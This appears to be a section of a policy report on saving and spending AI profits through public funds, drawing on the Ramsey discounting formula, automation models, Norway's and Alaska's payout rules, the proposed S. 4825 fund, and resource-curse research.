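Saving AI profits takes a dollar from someone alive now and gives it, with interest, to someone who comes later. Whether that is fair depends on how rich that person will be.

### The Ramsey formula

Economists compare the two people with a formula that goes back to a 1928 paper by Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician:

r = ρ + η·g

Here r is the discount rate, the yearly return a dollar must earn to be worth saving. Impatience, ρ, is how much less a person's welfare counts for each year it lies in the future. The growth rate of consumption per head is g, and η measures aversion to inequality. An extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

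Suppose impatience is 1 percent a year and η is 1.5. If consumption grows by 1 percent a year, the discount rate is 1 + 1.5 × 1, or 2.5 percent, so a fund that earns 3 percent after inflation is worth having. If consumption grows by 8 percent a year, the discount rate is 13 percent, far above the fund's return, so the fund is not worth having.

| Growth of consumption | Consumption in 30 years, compared with today | Value today of $1,000 paid out in 30 years |
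|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.35 times | $474 |
| 8% | 10 times | $23 |

At a 3 percent annual return, $1,000 grows to about $2,430 in 30 years. By today's standards, that is worth $1,150 if economic growth is slow and $56 if it is fast.

Ramsey thought it indefensible to give later people's welfare less weight, but removing this impatience lowers each discount rate by only one point. Aversion to inequality, measured by η, matters more. At 8 percent growth, the discount rate is 9 percent if η is 1 and 17 percent if η is 2. Hartwick's aim of constant consumption amounts to an extreme value of η, at which only the poorest generation counts. In a growing economy the poorest generation is the present one, so this aim would favour spending the rent at once.

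Fast growth would probably raise the return on savings too. If machines became productive enough to deliver 8 percent growth, a fund that owned some of them might earn 15 percent, and saving would pass the test again. Also, g should be the growth in consumption of the people the fund will pay. If most of the gains from AI went to a few owners, those people's consumption could grow far more slowly than the economy.

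### The advice to poor oil states

Economists who advise poor countries with new oil have already had to account for growth of this kind. The usual advice, which the International Monetary Fund often gave, was to save enough of the oil money to pay for a small, permanent rise in consumption. *Harnessing Windfall Revenues* (van der Ploeg and Venables, 2010) argues that this suits Norway or Kuwait better than Ghana or Uganda, because where people expect to become richer anyway, a permanent rise gives too much to descendants who will need it less.

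In their model, a poor country should raise consumption most in the early years. The increase then shrinks, but consumption always stays a little above the path it would have followed without oil. The country still saves part of the money, by repaying debt and building roads, power stations and other capital at home. If a government pays 10 percent on its foreign debt, repaying $100 million saves it $10 million a year, while the same sum in a fund of foreign shares and bonds might earn $3 million. Only a country whose windfall is large compared with its debts should build a sovereign wealth fund.

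*Managing Resource Revenues in Developing Economies* (Collier, van der Ploeg and colleagues, 2010) also puts domestic investment first, but recommends that governments raise consumption cautiously because oil revenue is so volatile. Van der Ploeg and Venables's model leaves out that volatility. It also assumes that the country can put all the money to good use, which Nigeria's record makes hard to believe.

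A rich country that develops AI is not short of capital, so it has less reason than a poor oil producer to keep the money at home. But it also expects to grow, and if AI raises everyone's income, the argument for spending early applies to the United States as much as to Ghana.

### A model in which every later generation loses

Economic growth does not guarantee that later generations will be better off. Sachs and Kotlikoff's *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (2012) describes a small model in which better machines help one generation and hurt all later ones.

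Each person lives for two periods. The young have no skills and no property, so they live on a wage. They spend half of it and invest the other half in machines or in their own skills. When they are old they live on what the machines and skills earn, and they leave nothing to their children. Machines and skills last for one period. Output is

Q = 10 × (L + uM)^0.6 × S^0.4

where L is the labour of the young, fixed at 1, M is the number of machines, S is the stock of skills and u is how much work one machine does. A machine can do everything a young worker can, so the two compete directly, while skilled older workers benefit from having more of either.

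At first u is 1. Then, without warning, it rises to 10 when generation 3 is young and generation 2 is old.

1. Output nearly triples, from 18.1 to 51.9, because the existing machines do ten times the work.
2. The wage of the young falls by half, since each of them now adds little to what the machines produce.
3. The old own the machines and the skills, so their income rises from 13.0 to 49.4. They spend all of it.
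4. Generation 3 saves half of a much smaller wage, and the economy has fewer machines and skills in the next period. Output drops to 27.7 and then to 22.7.
5. Savers also put less into skills, compared with machines, than they used to. That lowers the wage again, to 2.03, where it stays.

| Generation | Wage | Consumption when young | Consumption when old | Welfare | Welfare with a levy on machines |
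|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.10 | 2.55 | 13.0 | 5.76 | 5.76 |
| 2 | 5.10 | 2.55 | 49.4 | 11.22 | 10.48 |
| 3 | 2.53 | 1.27 | 25.7 | 5.70 | 19.32 |
| 4 | 2.03 | 1.01 | 20.6 | 4.58 | 16.25 |

Welfare here is the square root of the product of consumption when young and consumption when old. From generation 4 onwards, people's welfare is a fifth lower than generation 1's, as if they had lost a fifth of their consumption at both ages.

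Sachs and Kotlikoff describe a chain in which low saving pushes wages down further for each new generation. In their worked example, however, wages stop falling after two steps. Low saving reduces output, but after step 5 the wage depends only on how good the machines are.

The word "misery" could also mislead, because generation 4 consumes more over a lifetime than generation 1 (21.6 compared with 15.6). Its members are very poor when young but well off when old, because their savings earn a high return. They are still worse off overall, because consuming less in youth harms them more than consuming more in old age helps them. If the exponent on labour and machines were slightly higher, above two thirds rather than 0.6, every later generation would be better off in the same model.

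### Taxing the generation that gains

An economy that can produce more should be able to make everyone better off. Sachs and Kotlikoff achieve this with a one-time levy. When the machines improve, the government takes 0.25 of the 1.13 machines the old own. Those machines earn 6.3. The government uses 0.25 of that to replace them and gives the other 6.1 to the young, whose income rises to 8.6. In every later period, it again replaces its machines and gives the rest of their earnings to the young. The old keep 43.0, more than three times what they had expected, and the last column of the table shows that every generation gains.

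This is in effect a public fund that keeps its capital and pays out its return, but only to the young. If it paid everyone equally, as Alaska's does, half of the money would go back to the generation that had the windfall. The levy also has to come as a surprise, because savers would own fewer machines if they expected it.

Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), in *Robots*, show that a tax people expect can work too. In their simplest model, robots make goods without any labour, and investors who buy robots stop buying the machines that workers use. Later generations lose if

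ε ÷ (1 − ε) > s

where ε is the share of income that capital earns in ordinary production and s is the share of their income that the young save. If ε is a third, better robots harm later generations whenever the young save less than half. The government then taxes the capital income of the old in every period and gives the young enough to make up for the fall in wages. Saving stays where it was, output is higher and every generation gains. The proof assumes that savers put aside the same share of their income whatever return they get after tax, which is convenient and probably too optimistic.

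Sachs and colleagues find that when robots can make only some goods, a small improvement in robots can hurt later generations, while a large one helps them.

### What the pessimistic result depends on

*Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2019) reaches a similar result without letting machines replace workers directly. In the model, technical workers write code, meaning any instructions that help to produce goods. Code at first becomes useless after one generation, but then a sudden change lets 70 percent of it survive into the next. Coders prosper at first because they can sell the future use of their work, but later coders have to compete with the code that survives from earlier ones.

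If workers save 20 percent of their pay, national income first rises to 7.8 percent above its starting level, then falls to 4.2 percent below it. Wages end about a quarter lower. People who are young when the change happens gain 14.2 percent in lifetime welfare, while those born in the long run lose 16.5 percent. If workers save 85 percent, income ends 16.8 percent higher. Few people could save that much, but the comparison shows why a public fund might help, since it could do some of the saving that low-wage workers do not.

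In *Automation and Welfare*, a 2024 study for the International Monetary Fund, Ghazanchyan, Goumilevski and Mourmouras re-examined the original model and traced the loss to two assumptions, that machines are very good substitutes for unskilled workers and that parents leave their children nothing. About half of American households, however, plan to leave an estate. In their version of the model, if parents care enough about their children's welfare, they pass on part of their windfall, and every generation gains without any levy. Below that threshold, parents leave nothing and the young lose as before.

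Benzell and colleagues had already pointed to strong evidence that families do not share resources in this way. The two claims are compatible, since a parent can leave a child a house but not increase the bequest when the child's wage falls. Bequests also do not help children whose parents own nothing, but a fund could.

Ghazanchyan and colleagues also add a second kind of machine, AI, which imperfectly replaces skilled work. When AI becomes 16 percent more productive and robots only 6 percent, wages rise and all generations gain. They conclude that AI improves everyone's welfare, but when robots improve as fast as AI in another of their simulations, the consumption of the young falls. So the conclusion holds only if AI gets better at office work faster than robots get better at manual work. That fits the last few years, but it may not continue for the next thirty.

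### Harvesting an economy that AI owns

Korinek and Lockwood consider a more extreme future, in which AI systems own all the capital, decide how to use it and spend part of the output on goals of their own. People have no wages or shares and live entirely on tax revenue. If they tax heavily now, the AI economy grows more slowly and there is less to tax later. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing tree.

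Suppose the AI capital is worth 100 and grows to 120 in a year, after subtracting what the AI systems spend on themselves. The best tax is 4 percent of the 120, or 4.8, which leaves 115.2 to grow again. Human consumption then rises by about 15 percent a year. If people instead took the whole gain of 20 every year, the capital would stay at 100 and they would never get more than 20 a year. The 4 percent tax provides more than that after eleven years.

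The 4 percent equals the rate of human impatience and does not depend on how fast the AI economy grows, because Korinek and Lockwood set η to 1. Faster growth raises the return on each dollar left to grow, which is a reason to take less now. It also makes later people richer, which is a reason to take more. These effects cancel when η is 1. When η is 2, the second effect is stronger, and the best tax in the example rises to about 11 percent. Korinek and Lockwood report that most estimates put η above 1, so faster growth would usually justify taking more.

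In a rule that covers many generations, an impatience rate of 4 percent means that the welfare of people living in thirty years counts for less than a third of the welfare of people today. Anyone who rejects this, as Ramsey did, would take much less now. With impatience of 1 percent and η at 1, the best tax is 1 percent.

The tax also falls on the normal return, which Korinek and Lockwood would mostly leave untaxed as long as people own the capital. In this future, taxing it does little harm because, by assumption, the AI systems reinvest the same share of their resources whatever the tax, and because they cannot move to a country with a lower rate.

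### The workers who lose now

In a middle case, AI eventually makes almost everyone richer, but many people lose first. In Berg, Buffie and Zanna's model of automation for the International Monetary Fund, real wages fall in the short run and eventually rise, but this can take generations. The worst-off people are then those who lose their work in the next few decades, while their parents and grandchildren do better.

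The translator from the earlier example, whose pay fell from $50,000 to $30,000, might have grandchildren who live on $90,000. With η at 1.5, a dollar is worth about five times as much to the translator as to them. Even with no discount for impatience, a fund earning 3 percent a year would need 56 years to grow enough to make up for that. A government that expected this future should pay displaced workers straight away. It could even borrow to do so, instead of building a fund, and let richer taxpayers repay the debt later.

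It is less clear how heavily to tax capital in the meantime. *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* simulates the American economy and finds that workers themselves do best if the government lowers both capital taxes and transfers during the transition. But they gain only 0.7 percent, while entrepreneurs gain 21.6 percent. Workers would lose little by keeping the taxes, and might prefer to if they cared about the gap or doubted the model. The result is also for workers in general, and those who lose their jobs would miss the transfers most.

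### Saving as insurance

Nobody knows which of these futures will happen, and studies of AI's effect on jobs have so far had mixed results. Averaging the possible growth rates would understate the case for saving, because a dollar is worth more to people who turn out to be poor. Suppose that in thirty years people are equally likely to consume ten times as much as today, 1.35 times as much or, as in Sachs and Kotlikoff's model, a fifth less. With the same impatience and η as before, $1,000 paid out then is worth $23, $474 or $1,037 today. The average is $511, so a fund would need to earn only 2.3 percent a year for saving to be worthwhile. Without the worst outcome, it would need to earn 4.7 percent.

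Korinek and Lockwood make a related argument for public stakes in AI companies. If AI stalls, the shares earn little, but wages and the taxes on them do not fall. If AI replaces workers, tax revenue falls just as the shares become valuable. By this reasoning, the Sanders fund's concentration in AI companies would be an advantage, because a fund spread across all industries would gain less when AI took people's jobs.

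The insurance is incomplete, though. If AI raised wages and profits together, the fund would pay most when people were already earning more. If machines replaced workers but competition drove down AI profits, it would pay little when people needed it most, though lower prices would help. AI shares might also crash in an ordinary slump.

A government can correct saving too much more easily than saving too little. If everyone turns out to be rich, it can pay the savings out early, but if it has spent everything and wages collapse, it has nothing to pay out and a shrinking tax base from which to rebuild. Early payouts help only people who are still alive when it becomes clear how rich everyone will be. A translator who loses work in 2027 and gets nothing until 2057 has gone without help to fund protection for other people.

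## Rules that spend only the fund's return

A government that saves part of its AI income has to decide how much to withdraw each year. If ministers decided afresh every year, they would usually find something urgent to spend the money on, so many oil states follow, or say they follow, a rule. Most of the debate is about three kinds of rule.

### One windfall under three rules

Let M be the money in the fund, Q the present value of the income the state still expects to receive, and r the expected return after inflation.

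Under the permanent income rule, the state spends the return on its total wealth:

spending = r × (M + Q)

Under the bird-in-hand rule, it ignores income that has not arrived:

spending = r × M

Under a fixed-percentage rule, it spends a share p, set by law, of the fund's market value, which is often an average over several dates:

spending = p × average M

If p equals r and there is no averaging, the fixed-percentage rule is the same as the bird-in-hand rule. If p is higher than r, the state spends capital.

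The earlier example of an AI exporter shows the difference. Its developers earn 60 a year from foreigners for ten years, which is worth 512 today at 3 percent interest. Each rule bases a year's spending on the fund's balance at the start of that year, and the fixed percentage is 5 percent.

| Yearly spending | Permanent income | Bird-in-hand | 5% of market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 15.4 | 0 | 0 |
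| Year 5 | 15.4 | 7.2 | 11.6 |
| Year 10 | 15.4 | 16.2 | 24.9 |
| Year 11 | 15.4 | 18.0 | 27.4 |
| Year 45 | 15.4 | 18.0 | 13.8 |
| Fund at the end of year 10 | 512 | 600 | 549 |

The permanent income rule treats everyone alike, but only because the government knew at the start that the profits would last ten years. If they stop after five, the fund holds 237 and spending has to fall from 15.4 to 7.1. Under the bird-in-hand rule, the fund holds 300 and spending rises slightly, from 7.2 to 9. If the profits instead last twenty years, the bird-in-hand rule favors later generations, giving people in the first few years almost nothing and everyone after the twentieth 36 a year.

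Geologists can estimate how much oil a country has left, but nobody can survey future AI profits, so a government that followed the permanent income rule would be basing its spending on a market forecast. The bird-in-hand rule, which spends only the fund's return, looks like the safer starting point for AI, although it would leave less money for people who lose their jobs early.

### What a bad year does to everyone afterwards

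*Rethinking Fiscal Policy in Oil-Exporting Countries* (Mirzoev and Zhu, 2019) argues that the permanent income rule causes trouble even for an oil state with good forecasts. Mirzoev and Zhu, both economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), accept that the rule is the best policy in a world without surprises. In their example, a generation inherits $100 earning 5 percent and spends $5 a year. An accident then destroys $20. Under the rule, that generation and every one after it spends $4 a year, which is 5 percent of the remaining $80. Later generations might reasonably have asked the first to save a little more until the loss was made up. Spending $3 a year would have restored the $100 in about 14 years.

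In symbols, next year's wealth is this year's wealth W plus its return, minus spending, plus any surprise:

next year's W = W + r·W − spending + surprise

When spending is r·W, the two middle terms cancel. Wealth then changes only by the surprise, which no later decision reverses, so wealth follows a random walk. The surprises accumulate over many years, so people far in the future face a much wider range of outcomes than people now.

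Mirzoev and Zhu measured the effect by simulating 100,000 paths of the oil price in a model that roughly resembles the United Arab Emirates. Average spending stayed level across generations, but the spread around it kept widening. People who dislike risk are worse off with an uncertain income than with a certain one of the same average, so the rule is unfair to generations who live after the oil runs out. Compensating them for the uncertainty would require raising their average spending by 9 percent, which would take about $300 billion of extra inherited wealth. The rule is also unsafe because it does nothing to rebuild wealth after a run of low oil prices.

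One proposal is for the generations living on oil to save somewhat more at the start, and for the state to set a target for the wealth it will leave and spend less whenever it falls behind. But spending then moves more with the oil price. In the extreme case, a simulation that held wealth perfectly constant, government spending had to go below zero.

The argument applies equally to a bird-in-hand or a fixed-percentage rule, since each sets spending from the fund's current value. It is harder to say how much the argument matters for AI. The model keeps the state's other income constant, but if later generations grow richer, they need less compensation for risk. AI profits may also last for a shorter time than Gulf oil, leaving less time for surprises to accumulate, but each surprise could be much larger.

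### Norway: three percent, with room for slumps

Norway made the first payment into its fund, about 2 billion kroner, in May 1996, according to *The Finance Speech* by the fund's chief executive (Tangen 2026). In 2001 the government adopted a rule that spending from the fund should over time follow its expected real return, then estimated at 4 percent. It cut the figure to 3 percent in 2017 because it expected lower returns. The rule is close to bird-in-hand, since oil still under the sea doesn't count toward what the government can spend.

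Under the rule, as the IMF described it in 2025, the structural non-oil deficit should be about 3 percent of the fund's value at the end of the previous year. The finance ministry calculates this deficit as the gap between what the state spends and what it collects from everything except oil, after removing the effects of booms and slumps. In a recession, tax receipts fall and unemployment benefits rise, and the fund covers the larger deficit within the rule. A government may also choose to spend more to support the economy, as long as it spends less in good times.

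Governments have followed the rule loosely. Spending was above 4 percent in the first few years, partly because share prices fell soon after 2001, and ministers budgeted for more than 4 percent again after the 2008 financial crisis. Spending went over 3 percent during the pandemic. The Norwegian Government's *The Revised National Budget* (2026) puts spending at 2.6 percent of the fund in 2025 and 2.7 percent in 2026, down from the 2.8 percent parliament had approved. For 2027 the government has proposed 608.4 billion kroner, again 2.7 percent, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026).

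Discipline only partly explains why Norway has stayed below 3 percent. According to the IMF, the fund's value rose from about 400 to 490 percent of mainland output (the economy without oil and shipping) between 2023 and 2024. Three percent of that increase is 2.7 percent of output, and a government that added all of it to spending in a single year would probably have driven up prices. Staying below 3 percent is easy when the fund grows that fast. The country has also come to depend on the money. In the original 2026 budget, fund spending covered 26.8 percent of government expenditure, according to the Norwegian Government's *Fiscal policy in 2026*.

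MojaNorwegia's *Norwegian government wants to amend the budget* reports that the finance ministry thinks spending should be clearly below 3 percent of the fund in good times, as a buffer. The buffer is thin, because a 10 percent fall in the fund is enough to raise the same spending from 2.7 to 3 percent of its value. In early November, Money.pl's *Wyparowało 160 mld dol. Norweski fundusz stracił 8 proc. wartości* (2026) reported that the fund had lost 8 percent, or more than $160 billion, in just over four months, mainly on American companies.

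### Alaska: five percent of a five-year average

Alaska has used a fixed percentage since 2018. The legislature may draw 5 percent of the Permanent Fund's average market value over the first five of the last six years (the rate was 5.25 percent for the law's first three years). Because the most recent year doesn't count, lawmakers know the size of the draw well before they write the budget, and a crash doesn't reduce it until two years later.

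The averaging also makes the draw smaller than it sounds. If the fund's value in dollars grows by 3 percent a year, the average is about 8 percent below the latest value, and the state takes about 4.6 percent of the fund's current value. Alaska aims for a return of 5 percent above inflation, which is much more optimistic than Norway's 3 percent. If the actual return is closer to 3 percent, the fund will slowly shrink.

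Another limit matters more for an AI fund. Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal, so the legislature can spend only from a separate account that holds its earnings, which are dividends, interest, rent and the profit on assets it has sold. In a long slump that account could run dry while the fund as a whole still held tens of billions of dollars. The percentage is a ceiling, and the money still has to come from somewhere. (How the state splits the draw between dividends and its budget is a political fight of its own.)

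### What S. 4825 would pay

The Sanders bill, S. 4825, would let Congress appropriate 5 percent of the fund's average market value each year, after deducting running costs. Under the text in the U.S. Senate record, the average covers the month-end values of the same fiscal year, so Congress would have to budget from an estimate until the year was over. This is the least cautious of the arrangements described here. Norway uses a known value from the end of the previous year, and Alaska uses five older ones.

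Some of the values would be estimates. If a company's shares don't trade, the Treasury would set a price from the latest transaction, an appraisal or another reasonable method, and would have to update it only once a year. A price from a funding round could therefore keep the payout high for months after the market fell.

If the fund earns 3 percent a year after inflation and pays out 5 percent, the fund and its yearly payments will lose about half their real value in 34 years. Paying out only the 3 percent return would prevent this, but it would cut the promised $350 billion a year, about $1,000 a person, to $210 billion, or about $600.

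| Years from the start | Payment per person at 5% | Payment per person at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $600 |
| 25 | $600 | $600 |
| 34 | $500 | $600 |
| 100 | $130 | $600 |

These amounts are in today's dollars and assume a constant population. Most adults alive now would do better under the higher rate, so a vote would probably favor it.

A 3 percent return may be too pessimistic for this fund. Norway's fund keeps almost 30 percent of its money in bonds, while the Sanders fund would hold only shares, which have usually earned more than bonds. If AI shares returned 5 percent a year after inflation, the fund could pay out 5 percent a year and keep its value.

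A fund that holds one industry needs a higher average return to grow as fast as a diversified fund, because large swings in value reduce growth. If a fund rises 30 percent one year and falls 30 percent the next, its average return is zero, but $100 becomes $130 and then $91, a loss of 4.6 percent a year. With swings of 15 percent, $100 becomes $115 and then $97.75, a loss of only 1.1 percent a year. The fund with wider swings would have to earn about 3.5 percentage points more in an average year to keep up. No one knows whether AI companies will earn that much more.

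### Where the cash would come from

The halving in 34 years assumes that the fund can sell shares to cover the gap between 5 percent and what it earns. The bill bars any payout that would require such sales, so payouts would have to come from dividends.

The fund would own half of each company, so the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends for it to receive $350 billion. If NVIDIA paid out all its operating income, about $310 billion a year before tax, and kept nothing to invest, the fund would get $155 billion. Schena describes AI companies as "high-growth and cash-hungry" and asks how the government would earn an income from them.

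Large American companies have lately paid dividends of a little over 1 percent of their market value. At 1 percent, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $200 a person, a fifth of what the sponsor promises. Many companies prefer to return cash by buying back their own shares. A fund that cannot sell its shares gets a larger stake from a buyback, but no cash to pay out. If it holds 100 of a company's 200 shares and the company buys back 20 from private owners, the fund's stake rises from 50 percent to about 56.

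With half of the votes, the fund's managers could press for larger dividends. But the bill's goals for them are worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and don't include an income for the public. A developer that spends more than it earns would also have to borrow to pay a dividend or sell new shares, which would make it owe the levy again.

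The remaining option is for the Treasury to borrow the rest. If dividends brought in $70 billion a year and Congress paid out $350 billion, the gap would add $2.8 trillion to the national debt in ten years, before interest. Taxpayers would own a fund worth $7 trillion and owe a growing sum against it. Borrowing this way also spends capital, though less visibly than selling shares does.

Norway is in a far more comfortable position. Its oil and gas income was expected to bring the fund about €63 billion in 2026, according to DW's *Norway wealth fund sounds alarm on AI stock market bubble* (2026). The state planned to spend less than that from the fund, 579 billion kroner, or about €53 billion. When the oil runs out, the fund can still sell its investments.

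### An AI slump, in Norway and in an AI fund

Norway's fund is heavily exposed to AI, even though it invests all over the world. About a third of its shares are in technology companies. Norges Bank, the central bank that manages the fund, explains in a letter, *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index* (2026), that many of the fund's largest holdings depend on the same things, including returns on AI infrastructure, American technology regulation and access to advanced chips.

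The fund's managers test the portfolio each year against hypothetical crises. In the 2024 scenario, AI companies failed to meet expectations and the fund lost 18 percent, a figure some commentators still quote. The 2025 scenario was harsher because AI spending and market concentration had both grown. In that scenario, shares fall by 53 percent, bonds gain 10 percent and the fund loses 35 percent, or 7.4 trillion kroner, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Stress testing*. Replaying the 2008 financial crisis on the same portfolio gives a loss of about 30 percent. The managers choose these scenarios because they are severe, and consider them unlikely.

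A 35 percent fall would cut the fund from about 22.5 trillion kroner, the value implied by the 2027 budget proposal, to 14.6 trillion. The planned 608 billion would then be 4.2 percent of the fund, while the 3 percent norm would allow only about 439 billion. Closing the gap at once would mean cutting roughly 7 percent of all government spending, or raising taxes by the same amount, in the middle of a slump. The rule lets ministers close the gap gradually, but not put it off indefinitely. Chief Investment Officer's *Norges Bank CEO Warns Disasters, Crises Could Wipe Out $2.4T SWF* reports that Tangen worries about a lost decade in which the fund's transfers and tax revenue fall together while benefit costs rise.

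Norges Bank nevertheless advised against capping the fund's holdings in any company, sector or country. Since 1994, lower caps on single companies would have consistently reduced returns, and a cap on technology would miss companies in other sectors whose share prices also depend on AI. The bank prefers to accept the risk as part of owning the whole market. The fund can bear it because bonds cushion its losses, and a rebalancing rule makes it buy shares after large falls and sell them after rises.

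The Sanders fund would have neither. The estimated 53 percent fall is for shares from every industry and many countries, so a fund holding only AI companies would presumably lose more in the same slump. A 50 percent fall is therefore a fairly mild test. Suppose it comes at the start of a year, prices stay down, and the payments don't change the fund's value. Payments per person at 5 percent would be as follows.

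| | One-year average | Five-year average | Five-year payment as a share of the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | $1,000 | $1,000 | 5% |
| Year 1 | $500 | $900 | 9% |
| Year 2 | $500 | $800 | 8% |
| Year 3 | $500 | $700 | 7% |
| Year 4 | $500 | $600 | 6% |
| Year 5 | $500 | $500 | 5% |

Under the bill's one-year average, a family of four loses $2,000 a year almost at once, probably while some of its neighbours are losing their jobs. A five-year average makes the loss more gradual, but it takes an extra $350 billion from the fund over four years, a tenth of what is left after the crash. To make its payments, the fund would have to sell shares at the bottom of the market or, if it could not sell, rely on dividends just when its companies were least able to pay them.

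Averaging works best when prices recover. If they return to their old level after two years, the one-year rule pays $500 twice and then $1,000 again. Under the five-year rule, payments never fall below $800, but they don't return to $1,000 until the seventh year. Both rules pay out the same total. The Norges Bank letter notes that weak returns lasted for about a decade after two earlier peaks in the concentration of the American market, in the late 1960s and around 2000. A five-year average would have been too short to protect payments for that long.

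Averaging also weakens the best argument for a concentrated fund, which is that AI shares would soar just as machines took people's work. If the fund doubled in value for that reason, the one-year rule would immediately double the payment to $2,000. The five-year rule would raise it by only $200 a year, so someone who had been laid off would wait five years for the full increase. A fund meant mainly as insurance against job losses should probably average over a short period and accept payments that vary more from year to year, while a longer period suits a fund meant to give later generations a steady income. S. 4825 tries to serve both purposes.

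### Whether faster growth makes a larger payout safe

If AI makes the economy grow much faster, it seems natural to raise the payout. Part of that growth, however, is already in the share prices. For a company that grows steadily, a standard formula gives the dividend as a share of the price:

dividend ÷ price = r − g

where r is the return that investors require and g is the growth rate of the dividend. Suppose a company pays a dividend of 3 that grows by 5 percent a year, and investors require 8 percent. Its shares are worth 3 ÷ 0.03, or 100. Now investors come to expect growth of 7 percent. The shares jump to 3 ÷ 0.01, or 300, but the dividend this year is still 3.

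A payout of 5 percent would rise from 5 to 15, but the fund would have no more cash to pay it. Raising the percentage as well would count the same growth twice. If the forecast is right, the dividend will reach 15 after about 24 years, and a fund that cannot sell must wait until then. The bill's supporters expect AI to be enormously profitable, but the more growth investors expect, the smaller the share of its value that such a fund can pay out in cash now.

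Faster growth could also raise the return on capital throughout the economy. How much the state can then spend depends on whether the fund must only keep its buying power or must grow in line with national income. Suppose returns are 5 percent after inflation and national income grows by 2 percent a year. The state can spend 5 percent of the fund each year under the first rule, or 3 percent under the second. If AI raises growth to 8 percent and returns to 11 percent, the state can spend 11 percent under the first rule but still only 3 percent under the second. When later generations will be that much richer, there is little reason to insist on the second rule, so the payout could rise considerably.

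The percentage spent each year should go up after higher returns have arrived and lasted for some years. A few good years are weak evidence that returns will stay high. The Norwegian fund's shares returned more than 70 percent in the three years to 2026, and Norges Bank warned that this could not be expected to continue. Norway changed its own percentage once in sixteen years, lowering it after concluding that it had been too hopeful. An American fund could start at 3 percent and review the figure every ten years or so, but Congress would find it much easier to raise the figure than to cut it.

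## What the resource curse studies found, and what carries over

A rule for spending a fund's return works only if the government keeps to it, and many oil states had no rule or ignored the one they had. Proponents of the resource curse theory attribute this partly to the oil money itself. The evidence that resource wealth slows growth is weak, but some of the evidence that it makes government worse is stronger.

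### Four ways resource money could do harm

Foreigners who buy a country's oil also have to buy its currency, so the currency rises. Suppose a crown is worth a dollar, and a factory spends 90 crowns making each pump it sells abroad for $100. If the crown rises by 15 percent, the $100 brings in only 87 crowns, and the factory loses money on every pump. Economists call this Dutch disease, because manufacturers in the Netherlands struggled after the country began to export natural gas in the 1960s.

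Sachs and Warner (1997), in *Natural Resource Abundance and Economic Growth*, describe how spending oil money at home adds to the squeeze on manufacturing. People spend some of the money on things that can't be imported, such as houses and haircuts, and workers leave factories to provide them. A country that can afford to import manufactured goods loses nothing by this, unless factory work teaches skills or supports other industries in ways that building and hairdressing do not. Sachs and Warner concede that the evidence for such a difference is somewhat speculative.

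Resource prices also swing more than other prices. Companies that cannot predict next year's price put off investing. Governments that overestimate it start projects that make no sense when the price falls, as some did in the 1970s and 1980s.

Rent can draw people out of productive work. *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, 2006) models a country where each entrepreneur either runs a business or works full time at capturing rent, for instance through corrupt officials. Every entrepreneur who stops producing leaves the remaining businesses with fewer customers, so an extra dollar of rent can cost the country more than a dollar in lost production. Where courts and officials make capturing rent unprofitable, the extra dollar makes the country richer.

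The last danger is that a state funded by rents instead of taxes has no taxpayers to answer to. Political scientists call such a state a rentier state.

### Do resources slow growth?

Sachs and Warner compared each country's exports of farm products, minerals and fuels in 1970, as a share of its output, with its growth over the next 20 years. The average share was 16 percent. After adjusting for how rich each country was at the start, they found that a country with a share of 32 percent grew about 1.5 points a year more slowly than one at the average. Over 20 years, that would leave its income about 26 percent lower. Their smallest estimate was 0.6 points a year, or about 12 percent over the period. The pattern held when they adjusted for trade policy, investment and the rule of law, and when they left out eleven oil exporters.

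However, their measure can make a country look rich in resources mainly because it produces little else. If two countries each export $1 billion of copper, but one has an output of $4 billion and the other $40 billion, copper exports are 25 percent of output in the first and 2.5 percent in the second.

Brunnschweiler and Bulte (2008), in *The resource curse revisited and revised*, separate resource dependence, which Sachs and Warner measured, from resource abundance, the value of what is in the ground. They found that dependence had no effect on growth, while abundance was associated with faster growth and better institutions. The Broker's *The resource curse hype* gives Bulte's explanation: countries with bad institutions attract little investment, so they grow slowly and remain dependent on commodities. Sachs and Warner had partly anticipated this objection. They controlled for each country's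 growth in the 1960s, which would have reflected long-standing bad policies, and their result hardly changed.

Rick van der Ploeg and Steven Poelhekke replied to Brunnschweiler and Bulte in *The pungent smell of "red herrings"* (2010). They pointed out that the World Bank calculates the value of underground assets from current rents, so this value is not an independent measure of abundance. They also found a data error and several statistical problems. After correcting these, they found that resources neither helped nor harmed growth directly. But resource income made already volatile countries more volatile, which slowed their growth, while it raised growth in stable countries.

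Mehlum and colleagues reanalysed Sachs and Warner's own data on 87 countries from 1965 to 1990, and let the effect of resources vary with an index of institutions that runs from 0 to 1. The index averages scores for the rule of law, the quality of the bureaucracy, corruption, and the risk that the government will seize property or break contracts. Their main estimate is:

effect of resource exports on yearly growth = −14.34 + 15.40 × institutional quality

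The effect turns positive when institutional quality is above 0.93, which only 15 of the countries reached, including the United States, Canada, Norway and Australia. Mehlum and colleagues repeated the test with mineral production instead of all primary exports, and those results imply a much lower threshold of about 0.60. The table applies both estimates to a country whose resource share of output is 10 percentage points higher.

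| Institutional quality | Change in yearly growth, all primary exports | Change in yearly growth, minerals only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.97 points | −0.89 points |
| 0.50 | −0.66 points | −0.30 points |
| 0.83 (Ireland) | −0.16 points | +0.67 points |
| 1.00 | +0.11 points | +1.17 points |

Both columns show a curse in badly governed countries, but the level of governance at which it stops differs between them. The rule-of-law scores also date from 1982, well after the period began, so some countries may have scored well because their economies had grown.

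In *Natural Resources and Economic Growth*, Havranek, Horvath and Zeynalov (2016) pooled 605 estimates of the effect of natural resources on growth from 43 studies. About 40 percent of the estimates were negative, 40 percent showed no effect and 20 percent were positive. They judged overall support for the curse to be weak. An earlier version (2015), with 402 estimates, put the average correlation between resources and growth at −0.07, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Giving more weight to precise estimates changed the average to +0.02. Pooling can still give some papers more influence than others, since 52 of those 402 estimates came from a single paper by Brunnschweiler and Bulte.

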